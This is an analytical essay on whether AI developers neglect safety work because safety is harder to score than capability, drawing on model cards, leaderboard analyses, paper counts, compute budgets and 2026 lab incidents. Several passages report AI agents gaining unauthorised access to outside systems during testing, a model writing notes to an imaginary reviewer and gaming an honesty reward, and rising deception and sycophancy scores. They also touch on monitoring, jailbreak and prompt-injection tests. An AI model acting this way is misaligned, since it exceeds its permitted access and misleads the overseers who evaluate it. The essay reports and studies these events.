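Grok 4.1 has no ticks in either table. Yet xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports how often the model answered harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, and its results on AgentHarm and AgentDojo. AgentDojo tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. None of these tests is among Stanford HAI's nine. According to The AI Track's *xAI Launches Grok 4.1 Fast*, xAI also tested the model on MakeMeSay, which is one of the nine, so the table may have missed a result.

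Gemini 3 has no ticks for responsible AI either, but Google published a separate document on its dangers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and includes an exploratory look at whether the model might act against its developers' intentions. One of Anthropic's system cards is more than 150 pages long and includes a virology trial and a long series of hacking tests.

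Much of this material measures capability. Anthropic uses hard problems from SWE-bench Verified in its system card to help judge whether the model could be dangerous if it worked on its own, while Stanford HAI lists the same benchmark as a capability benchmark. A company needs to know what its model can do before it can say how dangerous the model is. But the length of a system card is a poor measure of how much work went into making the model safer.

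The gap is therefore mostly in whether scores can be compared, and much less in whether companies test for safety at all. Suppose one company reports that its model answers 1 per cent of harmful requests and another reports 3 per cent, each using its own private list. The second model may be safer if its developer wrote a harder list. An investor or journalist cannot tell which model is safer, and will probably focus on the programming scores instead.

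Stanford HAI gives two reasons for the shortage of comparable results. Some qualities are hard to score with one general measure. A fairness measure that suits a hiring program, for example, may be useless for medical diagnosis. Other qualities, such as refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks, are easier to compare, but developers differ in whether and how they report them. The claim about measurability accounts for the first reason. The second looks more like a choice by developers, and a company that expected to do badly in a comparison would have a commercial reason to avoid one.

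Later models might do better in the same table. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists WMDP and other tests of biological and hacking capability, so Grok 4.5 would get at least one tick.

### Prominence and timing

Safety results also tend to appear later or further down than capability results. Fortune (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI had released models before publishing their system cards. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4 when Fortune asked about one. Dan Hendrycks, who develops benchmarks and advises xAI, said the company had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no details of the results.

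More recent documents include safety but do not put it first. Google DeepMind's web page for Gemini 4 Argon, a model it announced in September 2026, puts praise from business customers ahead of its section on safety. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) goes from a short introduction straight to programming tests. Five days after publishing the card, xAI corrected several results, including those for self-harm and for MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

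Companies put what customers want to read first, so the order of a launch page fits the commercial explanation at least as well as the measurement one. The model card for Grok 4.1 is more informative, because xAI had safety scores that were worse than Grok 4's, published them and still released the model. According to The Decoder's comparison, the rate of deception on MASK rose from 0.43 to 0.49 when the model reasoned before answering, and to 0.46 when it did not. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, rose from 0.07 to 0.19 with reasoning and 0.23 without.

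Somebody had already measured the safety problem, and xAI went ahead with the release anyway. A single release is limited evidence, however, and xAI may have thought that better protection against harmful requests made up for the decline.

### Competing for a public rank

Capability scores can attract effort for the sake of publicity alone. On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts these votes into a score for each model. On the usual version of its scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

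1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64 per cent of the time. When Google announced Gemini 3, it mentioned the model's first place on this leaderboard, with 1501 points, before any of its science or mathematics results.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data from two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and then published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March.

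The best of many scores is inflated even when the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on which visitors happened to vote. If a company submits 27 identical copies of a model and luck typically moves a score by 10 points in either direction, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested this with two identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1052. Four other models ranked between them.

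The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues give two figures from their simulation that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing 20. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that such figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. LMArena estimates an advantage of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would give a model a less than 52 per cent chance of beating an equal rival. It expects even this advantage to disappear as new votes come in, and points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap.

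Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena's reputation depends on people trusting its rankings. LMArena denies favouring large companies and says that any developer may test privately if it has capacity to run the tests. It also promised to mark some scores as provisional when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that an earlier reply from LMArena did not address what he saw as the main point, that letting companies choose their best score encourages them to game the rankings.

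The claim about AI depends less on how much the scores rose than on how much effort companies diverted to raising them. Nobody outside Meta knows how much effort the 27 versions took. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that developers commonly finish with several candidate versions, so trying them all on the leaderboard may have taken little extra work. A company can also learn from visitors' votes which version people like, which is commercially useful.

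Another of their experiments distinguishes more clearly between a higher score and a better model. They trained a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested it on ArenaHard, a benchmark designed to resemble the site. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the data did little to improve its performance on other tasks. A company that trained its models this way would gain more publicity than capability. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to the live site. The experiment also doesn't show that any company has trained its models this way.

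No safety contest is similarly prominent. Stanford HAI notes that the best-known public evaluators, including LMArena, mostly rank models on reasoning, programming, mathematics and work with images or other media.

### The rise in safety papers

Research papers show a different pattern. In 2026 a group of researchers had a language model classify all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. The model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, in the safety class.

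| Year | Safety share (per cent) | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3 | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7 | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7 | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0 | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5 | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2 | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1 | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3 | 999 | 11,979 |

The figures for 2026 leave out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers, so the omission probably makes little difference. In 2025, the last complete year, the share was already about 18 times its 2019 level.

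A language model that sees only a title and an abstract will make mistakes, and even people find it hard to separate safety from reliability. In 2019 the model labelled only 0.3 per cent of papers as safety papers. Even if all of those were mistakes, the same error rate in 2026 would produce only about 40 false safety papers, far too few to explain the count of 999. The error rate may have risen, though, because many more papers now deal with chatbots, and their abstracts may mention safety because it is fashionable, which would be a mild form of safetywashing. The count also misses workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

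An older and broader estimate was less encouraging. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project that tracks research and technology worldwide, trained a model to find safety articles among hundreds of millions of publications. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 between 2017 and 2022, or 2 per cent of all AI research. The number grew by 315 per cent over the period, while robotics research grew by 54 per cent, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. An update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023 and still put the share at about 2 per cent.

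ETO's definition includes topics such as gender bias and explainable machine learning, so its 2 per cent is not comparable with the conference figures. The two sources also do not contradict each other, because ETO's update stops in 2023, just before the largest jump in the conference table.

The rise counts against a simple version of the claim, in which researchers avoid safety because they cannot score it. Safety's share of papers grew about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, even though safety did not become as easy to score as programming. A defender of the claim could answer that researchers built many safety benchmarks during those years, and that these benchmarks led to more papers. Checking this would require finding out whether the growth came mainly in topics that had gained a benchmark.

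Academic careers may also reward safety work better than the claim suggests. In ETO's update, the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. A few very famous papers can raise an average, and citations don't measure whether research prevented harm. But universities can still count citations when deciding whom to promote, even if they cannot judge whether a paper made anyone safer.

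### What companies publish and what they keep

The conference figures are much weaker evidence about effort inside companies, because most of the new safety papers come from elsewhere. The researchers who classified the papers also looked for links to a list of safety organisations and funders. They found links for five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 they could check in 2026. They may have missed about a tenth of the links, too few to change the trend.

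Authors from Google DeepMind appear on 107 of the safety papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. Many of these papers also have university authors, so the counts overstate what the companies did alone. ETO's broader count of company articles from 2019 to 2024 includes 326 from Microsoft, 241 from IBM and 93 from the engineering company Robert Bosch. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in its top ten, partly because they publish a lot of research on their own websites.

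Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, allowed for this by adding papers from the two companies' websites. They compared five AI companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, and divided the credit for each paper according to where its authors worked, so OpenAI got half a paper if two of the four authors were there. Safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12 per cent of the universities'.

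Published papers are not good evidence that companies devote more of their effort to safety than universities do, because companies have a reason to publish safety research and keep capability research secret. Strauss and colleagues report that companies published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was steepest at Google DeepMind, possibly because it wanted to protect its competitive position.

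Safety's share of a company's papers can be misleading, because it can rise while the company's work stays the same. In an invented example, a company has ten safety projects and 90 capability projects and publishes all of them, so safety makes up 10 per cent of its papers. The next year it does the same work but publishes only 30 of the capability projects, and safety's share rises to 25 per cent.

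Trends at individual companies are just as hard to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The author suggests that Anthropic's share may have fallen simply because its capability teams became more vocal. The method also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project.

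Strauss and colleagues found that companies' research concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release, while research on ethics and bias was largely left to universities. Yet bias is one of the easier topics to score, at least crudely, because benchmarks such as BBQ and CrowS-Pairs already exist. Measurability alone therefore does not explain which topics companies study.

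The companies also published little about harm after release. A keyword search of titles and abstracts found about eight company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation, and nine company papers and 53 university papers on medical uses. Companies hold detailed records of how people use their models, so they can measure these problems more easily than any university. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, including the risk of lawsuits, and a belief among researchers that catastrophic risks deserve priority. Either would lead companies away from a topic they could measure, though they may be studying these harms privately.

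### Whether easily scored topics dominate

The conference papers allow a rough test of the streetlight effect, because the language model also sorted the safety papers into 17 topics. These are some of them:

| Topic | What researchers study | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a model works internally | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
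| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to inputs designed to cause errors | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Protections against misuse | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising models on tasks people struggle to check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether a model could help cause serious harm | 55 |
| Scheming and deception | Whether a model hides its intentions | 34 |

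Some of this fits the streetlight effect. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards together account for 783 papers, a third of the total, and researchers in all three can count how many attacks succeed. Scheming, where success is much harder to recognise, accounts for 34 papers.

Interpretability fits this pattern less well. It is the largest topic, with 19 times as many papers as scheming, even though Ren and colleagues left it out of their study because it lacked well-established benchmarks. Researchers may choose it because they can do it on a small, freely available model without help from a company. They would still be choosing convenient work, but for reasons that have little to do with benchmark scores.

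The age of the topics could instead explain the differences. Adversarial robustness was already the largest topic between 2020 and 2022, whereas research on scheming and dangerous capabilities grew from almost no papers after that. Older topics therefore had more years to accumulate papers in the total for 2019 to 2026.

Dangerous-capability evaluations are therefore a better comparison for scheming than interpretability is. Scheming and dangerous-capability evaluations are both new topics, but a test of whether a model can break into a computer produces a clear score. If measurability mattered a great deal, dangerous-capability evaluations should be far ahead, but they have only a modest lead of 55 papers to 34. The true lead may be larger, because companies put many of their dangerous-capability results in system cards instead of conference papers. A better test would be to have people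 who had not seen the counts rate how easily each topic can be scored, and then compare how fast the topics grew in their first few years.

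## Where companies and funders put money, staff and computing power

Papers record only the work that researchers choose to publish. Budgets and staff lists would be better evidence of what companies and funders value, but few are public. The most complete figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts when it sold shares to the public in autumn 2026.

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the computing costs in that filing, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists the company's long-term commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports a separate estimate by the company. The staff figures come from Observer's *The 14 Executives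 Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) and, for OpenAI, from Fore.

The British government and Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, have announced funding for AI safety.

| Resource | Amount | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety computing | About 6% of its computing for AI research and development | 13–20 July 2026 | The company's own estimate |
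| Anthropic's training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion, 66% of its computing bill | First half of 2026 | Capability work, safety work and staff use of its models |
| Anthropic's service to paying customers | $2.38 billion, at most 27% of its computing bill | First half of 2026 | Running its models for customers |
| Anthropic's future commitments | $900.9 billion | October 2026 | Long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing |
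| Anthropic's staff | About 2,300 | End of 2025 | All employees |
| OpenAI's staff | About 4,000 | 2026 | All employees |
| Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research | About $40 million | February 2025 | Grants it planned to make over five months |
| Britain's AI safety taskforce | £100 million | 2023 | Initial funding for what became the AI Safety Institute |

Neither headcount separates safety staff from capability staff, and Anthropic's is out of date. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the last 12 months, which implies at least 5,000 employees. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how AI companies divide their research spending and how researchers use their time, because the existing data are mainly capability benchmarks.

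The 6 per cent is the only figure in the table that compares safety with capability inside a company. It covers a single week and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions could count as either safety or capability work. If such training took 4 per cent of research computing, reclassifying it as safety would raise the safety share from 6 to 10 per cent.

A share of computing power also differs from a share of effort, since reading a model's transcripts takes many hours of work but little computing power. If a company had 20 safety researchers who each used 3 units of computing power and 80 capability researchers who each used 12, safety would have a fifth of the researchers but only about 6 per cent of the computing power.

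### Dividing data-centre spending by safety grants

The industry spends far more on data centres than safety researchers receive in grants. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) says that AI investment this year is on track to exceed the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest national economies. Critics often compare data-centre spending with safety grants, but that comparison includes all the costs of capability work and only a small part of the costs of safety work.

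Anthropic's figures show how misleading this comparison can be. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, more than 220 times Open Philanthropy's $40 million. Some of the bill paid for serving customers and free users, leaving about $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. If 6 per cent of that went to safety, Anthropic spent roughly $356 million on computing for safety in six months, about nine times the grantmaker's offer. Excluding the cost of serving users and counting the $356 million as safety spending brings the ratio down to about 14 to one.

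This is only an illustration, because the July week may have been unusual, the category in the accounts may not match the one in Anthropic's estimate, and the grants were for researchers everywhere. Fourteen to one is still a large gap. But most of the correction came from the company's internal safety work, which other developers mostly do not disclose, and much less came from excluding the cost of serving customers. The share of Anthropic's computing bill spent on serving paying customers fell from 44 per cent in the first half of 2025 to at most 27 per cent a year later.

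Future commitments are even harder to classify as capability or safety spending. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a tally of up to $807 billion for computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade, some of it under conditional agreements. A company can use the same chips to serve a customer, train a larger model or test whether that model lies, and may not decide which until the chips arrive.

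### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and gave it four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured, for use over those four years.

The words "to date" made the promise smaller than it sounded, because the amount would stay the same while OpenAI bought more chips. Suppose the company had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and 400 two years later. If the team could use 20 units every year, its share would have fallen from 20 to 5 per cent. If the 20 units had to last four years, it would have had 5 a year, or about 1 per cent of the new total.

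Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team, that the team had never come close to receiving 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By 2025 Leike led alignment science at Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

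Computing power is easy to count, so OpenAI could have known exactly how far it was from keeping its promise, but it had no comparable figure for what it would gain by keeping it. A product team that wants the same chips can estimate the sales they will bring in. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing for paying customers, and the company says demand has consistently exceeded its supply. OpenAI's figures in 2024 were surely different, but its managers faced the same kind of choice.

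In December 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one. The team scored how much of the stronger model's ability the method recovered, but having a score evidently did not get the team its chips.

The episode looks more like a contest over scarce computing power than a measurement problem. Leike himself blamed the priority given to products. Measurement may have helped decide who lost, but showing that would require knowing whether OpenAI also turned down requests for computing power from capability researchers who had no scores. The public accounts come mostly from people sympathetic to the safety team. The episode also shows a weakness in proposals to give safety a fixed share of a budget, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the team was getting its 20 per cent.

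### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The commercial explanation predicts that companies will move resources without a new safety score, and the events of summer 2026 provide a rough test of this. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests.

Both companies paused some training within weeks. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also introduced monitoring tools that alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and automatically pause the activity if the alert is not resolved in that time.

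Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For several weeks it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model earns rewards for succeeding. The company told Axios that it wanted time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated computers that run these tasks (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August most of this training had resumed, though some high-risk environments were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring.

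Both companies acted in response to a public event, without waiting for a benchmark, and in Anthropic's case the event was at a rival. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the company's earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It already had those transcripts and could search them automatically, but had generally reviewed only a sample, so the difficulty of measuring the problem doesn't explain the delay.

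Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the attack on Hugging Face the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". That reaction could plausibly explain a quick response, and it has little to do with scores. Both companies also risked losing customers and facing new laws because of the incidents, so the pauses fit the commercial explanation well.

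#### The 150 engineers

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company's post that first made the number public says the effort began in early April, months before the company knew about any of the breaches. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* instead presents the move as part of the response to them. Researchers left training teams to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

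Anthropic says it made the April effort because its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using far more autonomous agents, and it was adding computer systems faster than its security team could protect them. It was therefore responding to dangers it expected, some of which it knew about from measuring its models' capabilities. It also had a strong commercial reason to act, since a thief who copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) could take the company's most valuable asset.

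The 150 engineers were equal to about 6.5 per cent of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and to a smaller share of its staff by April. Not all of them should count as safety staff, because stopping an AI agent from escaping is safety work but keeping a service running for customers is not.

The move was also temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer, before the breaches became known. This arrangement suits security work because engineers can count the accounts that still have access to model weights, or the computers that can still send data out. Such criteria would be much harder to write for a team studying deception. Measurability may therefore affect which safety problems a company can solve by adding staff temporarily.

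Anthropic also slowed some training before any public incident. In February it discarded three days of training on a Mythos model after noticing that the model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer in its code. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April the company stopped all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because flawed tasks were appearing faster than reviewers could fix them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments.

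In the February case, staff acted on something odd they had read, without being prompted by a benchmark or a scandal. But three days is a small sacrifice, and models that cheat in training may also be worse products.

#### A longer delay

A larger shift followed in the autumn. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that the company wanted to secure the model's weights better and align the model more closely with its developers' intentions, and that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay.

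Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The second group is about 2 per cent of the company's 5,000 employees, but its members have scarcer skills than a typical employee, so the loss to capability work may be larger than the percentage suggests.

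If Amodei's account is right, a company moved staff to safety work without a scandal or a new score to prompt it. The summer's events probably still had some influence. Anthropic had written in August that the July incidents made better security more urgent than it had believed. By then, more than a thousand employees of AI companies, including senior executives, had signed a statement asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development.

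Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. The company described the delay in its prospectus as a risk to investors a month before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. It also kept releasing products, including new versions of two models ten days before its shares began trading. The writer still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

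Delaying one training run does not leave its chips idle, since Anthropic has more demand from customers than it can meet. The company could have used them for safety research, for other capability research or to earn money, and the announcement doesn't show which. The staff transfers are better evidence of a shift towards safety, though they are too recent for anyone to know whether they will outlast the delay.

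### What investors and recruits reward

Anthropic's prospectus shows what the company thinks investors want to know, though the law also dictates some of its contents. Much of it concerns sales. The Indian Express highlights two of its figures: more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in a year, up from about 950, and existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Investors with figures like these have little need for benchmarks to predict whether customers will pay for the models.

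Anthropic's S-1 treats safety mostly as a risk. Mint counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages. The first is that the company's models have behaved in unintended ways and may do so again. Anthropic also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down both the danger and how much it would give up to avoid that danger, to sound like a normal business. If so, the company expects investors to see safety mainly as a cost, which fits the commercial explanation.

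Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, but this is weak evidence of what investors think of spending on safety. A widely used share index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, and readers of the prospectus already knew about the delay.

Benchmark-like numbers probably matter more when investors are judging the whole industry, or young companies with few sales. The best example is a graph by METR, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. It shows METR's estimates of how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of Sequoia, a prominent venture capital firm, called the growth of this figure the exponential curve to bet on. Assuming it would keep doubling about every seven months, they expected AI agents to do a full day's work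 reliably by 2028 and a year's work by 2034.

That is direct evidence that some investors cite a capability score when explaining where to put money, but not that the score changed their minds. Investors who already wanted to back AI had good reason to quote a striking graph, and they were interested in long tasks because customers would pay for them.

The "race to the top" that Anthropic promotes can also work through job applicants, without a score. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He sees a similar effect with some customers and journalists. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that applicants may name whatever they think Anthropic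 wants to hear, which would mislead its rivals. This mechanism favours practices that people can see and describe, even if they can't measure them. A careful study of deception might qualify if the company discussed it publicly.

### Safety donors and capability tests

Safety grantmakers may need to ask who benefits from METR's graph, because METR relies on donations and set out to reduce risk. One critic, who built a task for METR's tests, now regrets work of this kind. The critic argues that the graph has been more useful to AI companies and investors than to the public, and suspects that it brought in more venture funding. The most widely read articles about the graph did not emphasize safety much more than other writing about advanced AI did.

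The critic also compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular rate. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that his law had become something of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly. A published trend in AI capability could become a target in the same way, even if no company trains its models on METR's tasks.

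Others doubt that the graph had so much influence. METR published it in March 2025, so it cannot have affected the models in the early part of the trend. Progress also depends on computing power and data, which companies were already buying in large amounts. The graph also helped people who worry about AI to forecast when it might become dangerous. The critic accepts that governments seem to learn from such evidence and that safety researchers use it to judge whether a model could cause a particular kind of harm.

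The two sides disagree mainly about who acts on a capability test. A donation that funds a test improves safety if a regulator uses the result to require stronger safeguards, but it helps capability work if an investor uses the result to justify a larger data centre. Donors usually cannot control who uses the result, because regulators and investors both see it once it is published. Donors still find capability tests attractive because they produce a clear number that newspapers will print.

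Grantmakers' calls for proposals show some preference for tests. In 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of how well AI agents perform consequential tasks, and in early 2025 it asked for better tests of dangerous capabilities. But it also sought proposals for work that is harder to measure. Its $40 million call of February 2025 covered 21 research areas, including interpretability and some theoretical work with no standard score.

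The Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a meeting that Singapore's government organised in May 2026, has a similar mixture. It was meant to persuade public and private funders to let safety research keep pace with capability. Its more than 100 contributors from 13 countries asked for harder tests of hacking ability and for studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker. They also wanted ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models, and tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, which nobody can yet score with confidence.

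These documents record what funders invite and what researchers recommend, but not which proposals win. A grantmaker could ask for theoretical work and then reject most of it because the applicants couldn't promise results. A much better test of whether it favours work with countable results would be to have outside experts rate the proposals' quality without knowing which were accepted, then compare the accepted proposals with the rejected ones.

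Casper and Mindermann also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. For sexual images of children, for instance, the science is comparatively mature, and the main obstacles are a lack of common standards and adoption. More money for research or tests, from any source, would do little to remove such obstacles.

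Some effective altruists, who try to direct donations to where they do the most good, apply a standard like TW123's and avoid funding work that companies would soon do anyway. Since the attack on Hugging Face, AI companies have had stronger commercial reasons to invest in monitoring and security, so a grant for that work may only save them money. On this view, donors should prefer political advocacy, ways of verifying international agreements, or ambitious research that no company would fund. The results of most such work are hard to measure, so a grantmaker who accepted the argument would have to defend spending with few results to show for it.

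The critic of METR's graph suggests that a test still deserves safety money if it implies what developers ought to change. A test of how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning qualifies, because a developer can respond to a poor result by making the model easier to monitor. A longer time horizon doesn't imply any such change, and an investor can read it as a reason to build more of the same.

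## Whether automated research favours work that can be scored

AI companies now use their own models to do part of their research. This could widen the advantage capability work already gets from quick trial and error, whatever managers or funders reward. If AI systems are best at research that a computer can check, and capability work includes more of it than safety work does, automation will speed up capability work more, even in a company that gives both the same budget.

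Automatic checks matter first in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Automatic tests can score a huge number of attempts at a programming problem with little human effort, but an expert has to read a memo on deception to score it. Checks matter again when a company uses the model, because an agent can work by trial and error overnight only if something can score its attempts without staff present.

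AI systems have improved quickly at research tasks of this kind. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from a success rate of roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to saturating the benchmark 15 months later.

An invented example shows how unequal the effect could be. Suppose computers can check 80 per cent of capability work and 30 per cent of safety work, and agents do the checkable part ten times as fast as people but can't help with the rest. A capability project that used to take 100 days would take 28, while a 100-day safety project would still take 73. Infinitely fast agents would reduce these to 20 and 70 days, the time needed for the uncheckable work.

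### How far the two kinds of research differ

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" research mainly by whether a figure improved, and he thinks capability work has a lot of this. They judge "normal science" by whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. They have to judge conceptual research by thinking about it, because neither experiments nor proofs can settle the matter.

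Carlsmith thinks much alignment research looks like normal science, though some of it is conceptual. He is fairly hopeful because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. Agents could also do a lot of experimental work on better ways to evaluate the conceptual research.

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that capability researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, so they can repeatedly train a model, test it and adjust the training. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will misbehave once it is in use, but they have to infer this from indirect measures such as honesty tests. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds that the most direct test, releasing a superintelligence and correcting it if it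 causes a catastrophe, would be too dangerous to run.

Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly that automated safety research will be wrong without anyone noticing. One difficulty is combining evidence. Suppose five tests would each miss a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. All five will miss about one such model in 3,000 if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in five if they share a single blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to share more blind spots than research by people, because the agents have the same weights and training data.

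Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that not all capability research consists of improving a measurable score either. Problems with evaluating research will slow its automation too, and companies will work hard to solve them because so much valuable automation depends on doing so. Safety researchers could then use the solutions, though Carlsmith warns that these might arrive too late.

One informal forecast suggests that other differences between the fields matter about as much as checkability. Its writer rated five areas of safety research and five of capability research on seven factors, then combined these ratings with ratings from AI models, all of them guesses. Capability research scored 6.45 out of ten for how easily it could be sped up, and safety research scored 5.21. Capability research led by about 4 points on how easily people can check results. But safety research led by about 3.6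 points on an equally weighted factor, how little the work depends on computing power, since extra AI labour helps little when a team is waiting for chips. These two factors nearly cancel out. Most of the remaining gap came from capability work's greater reliance on routine engineering, its commercial value, and the risk that AI systems would sabotage safety research.

### Ten failures with scores

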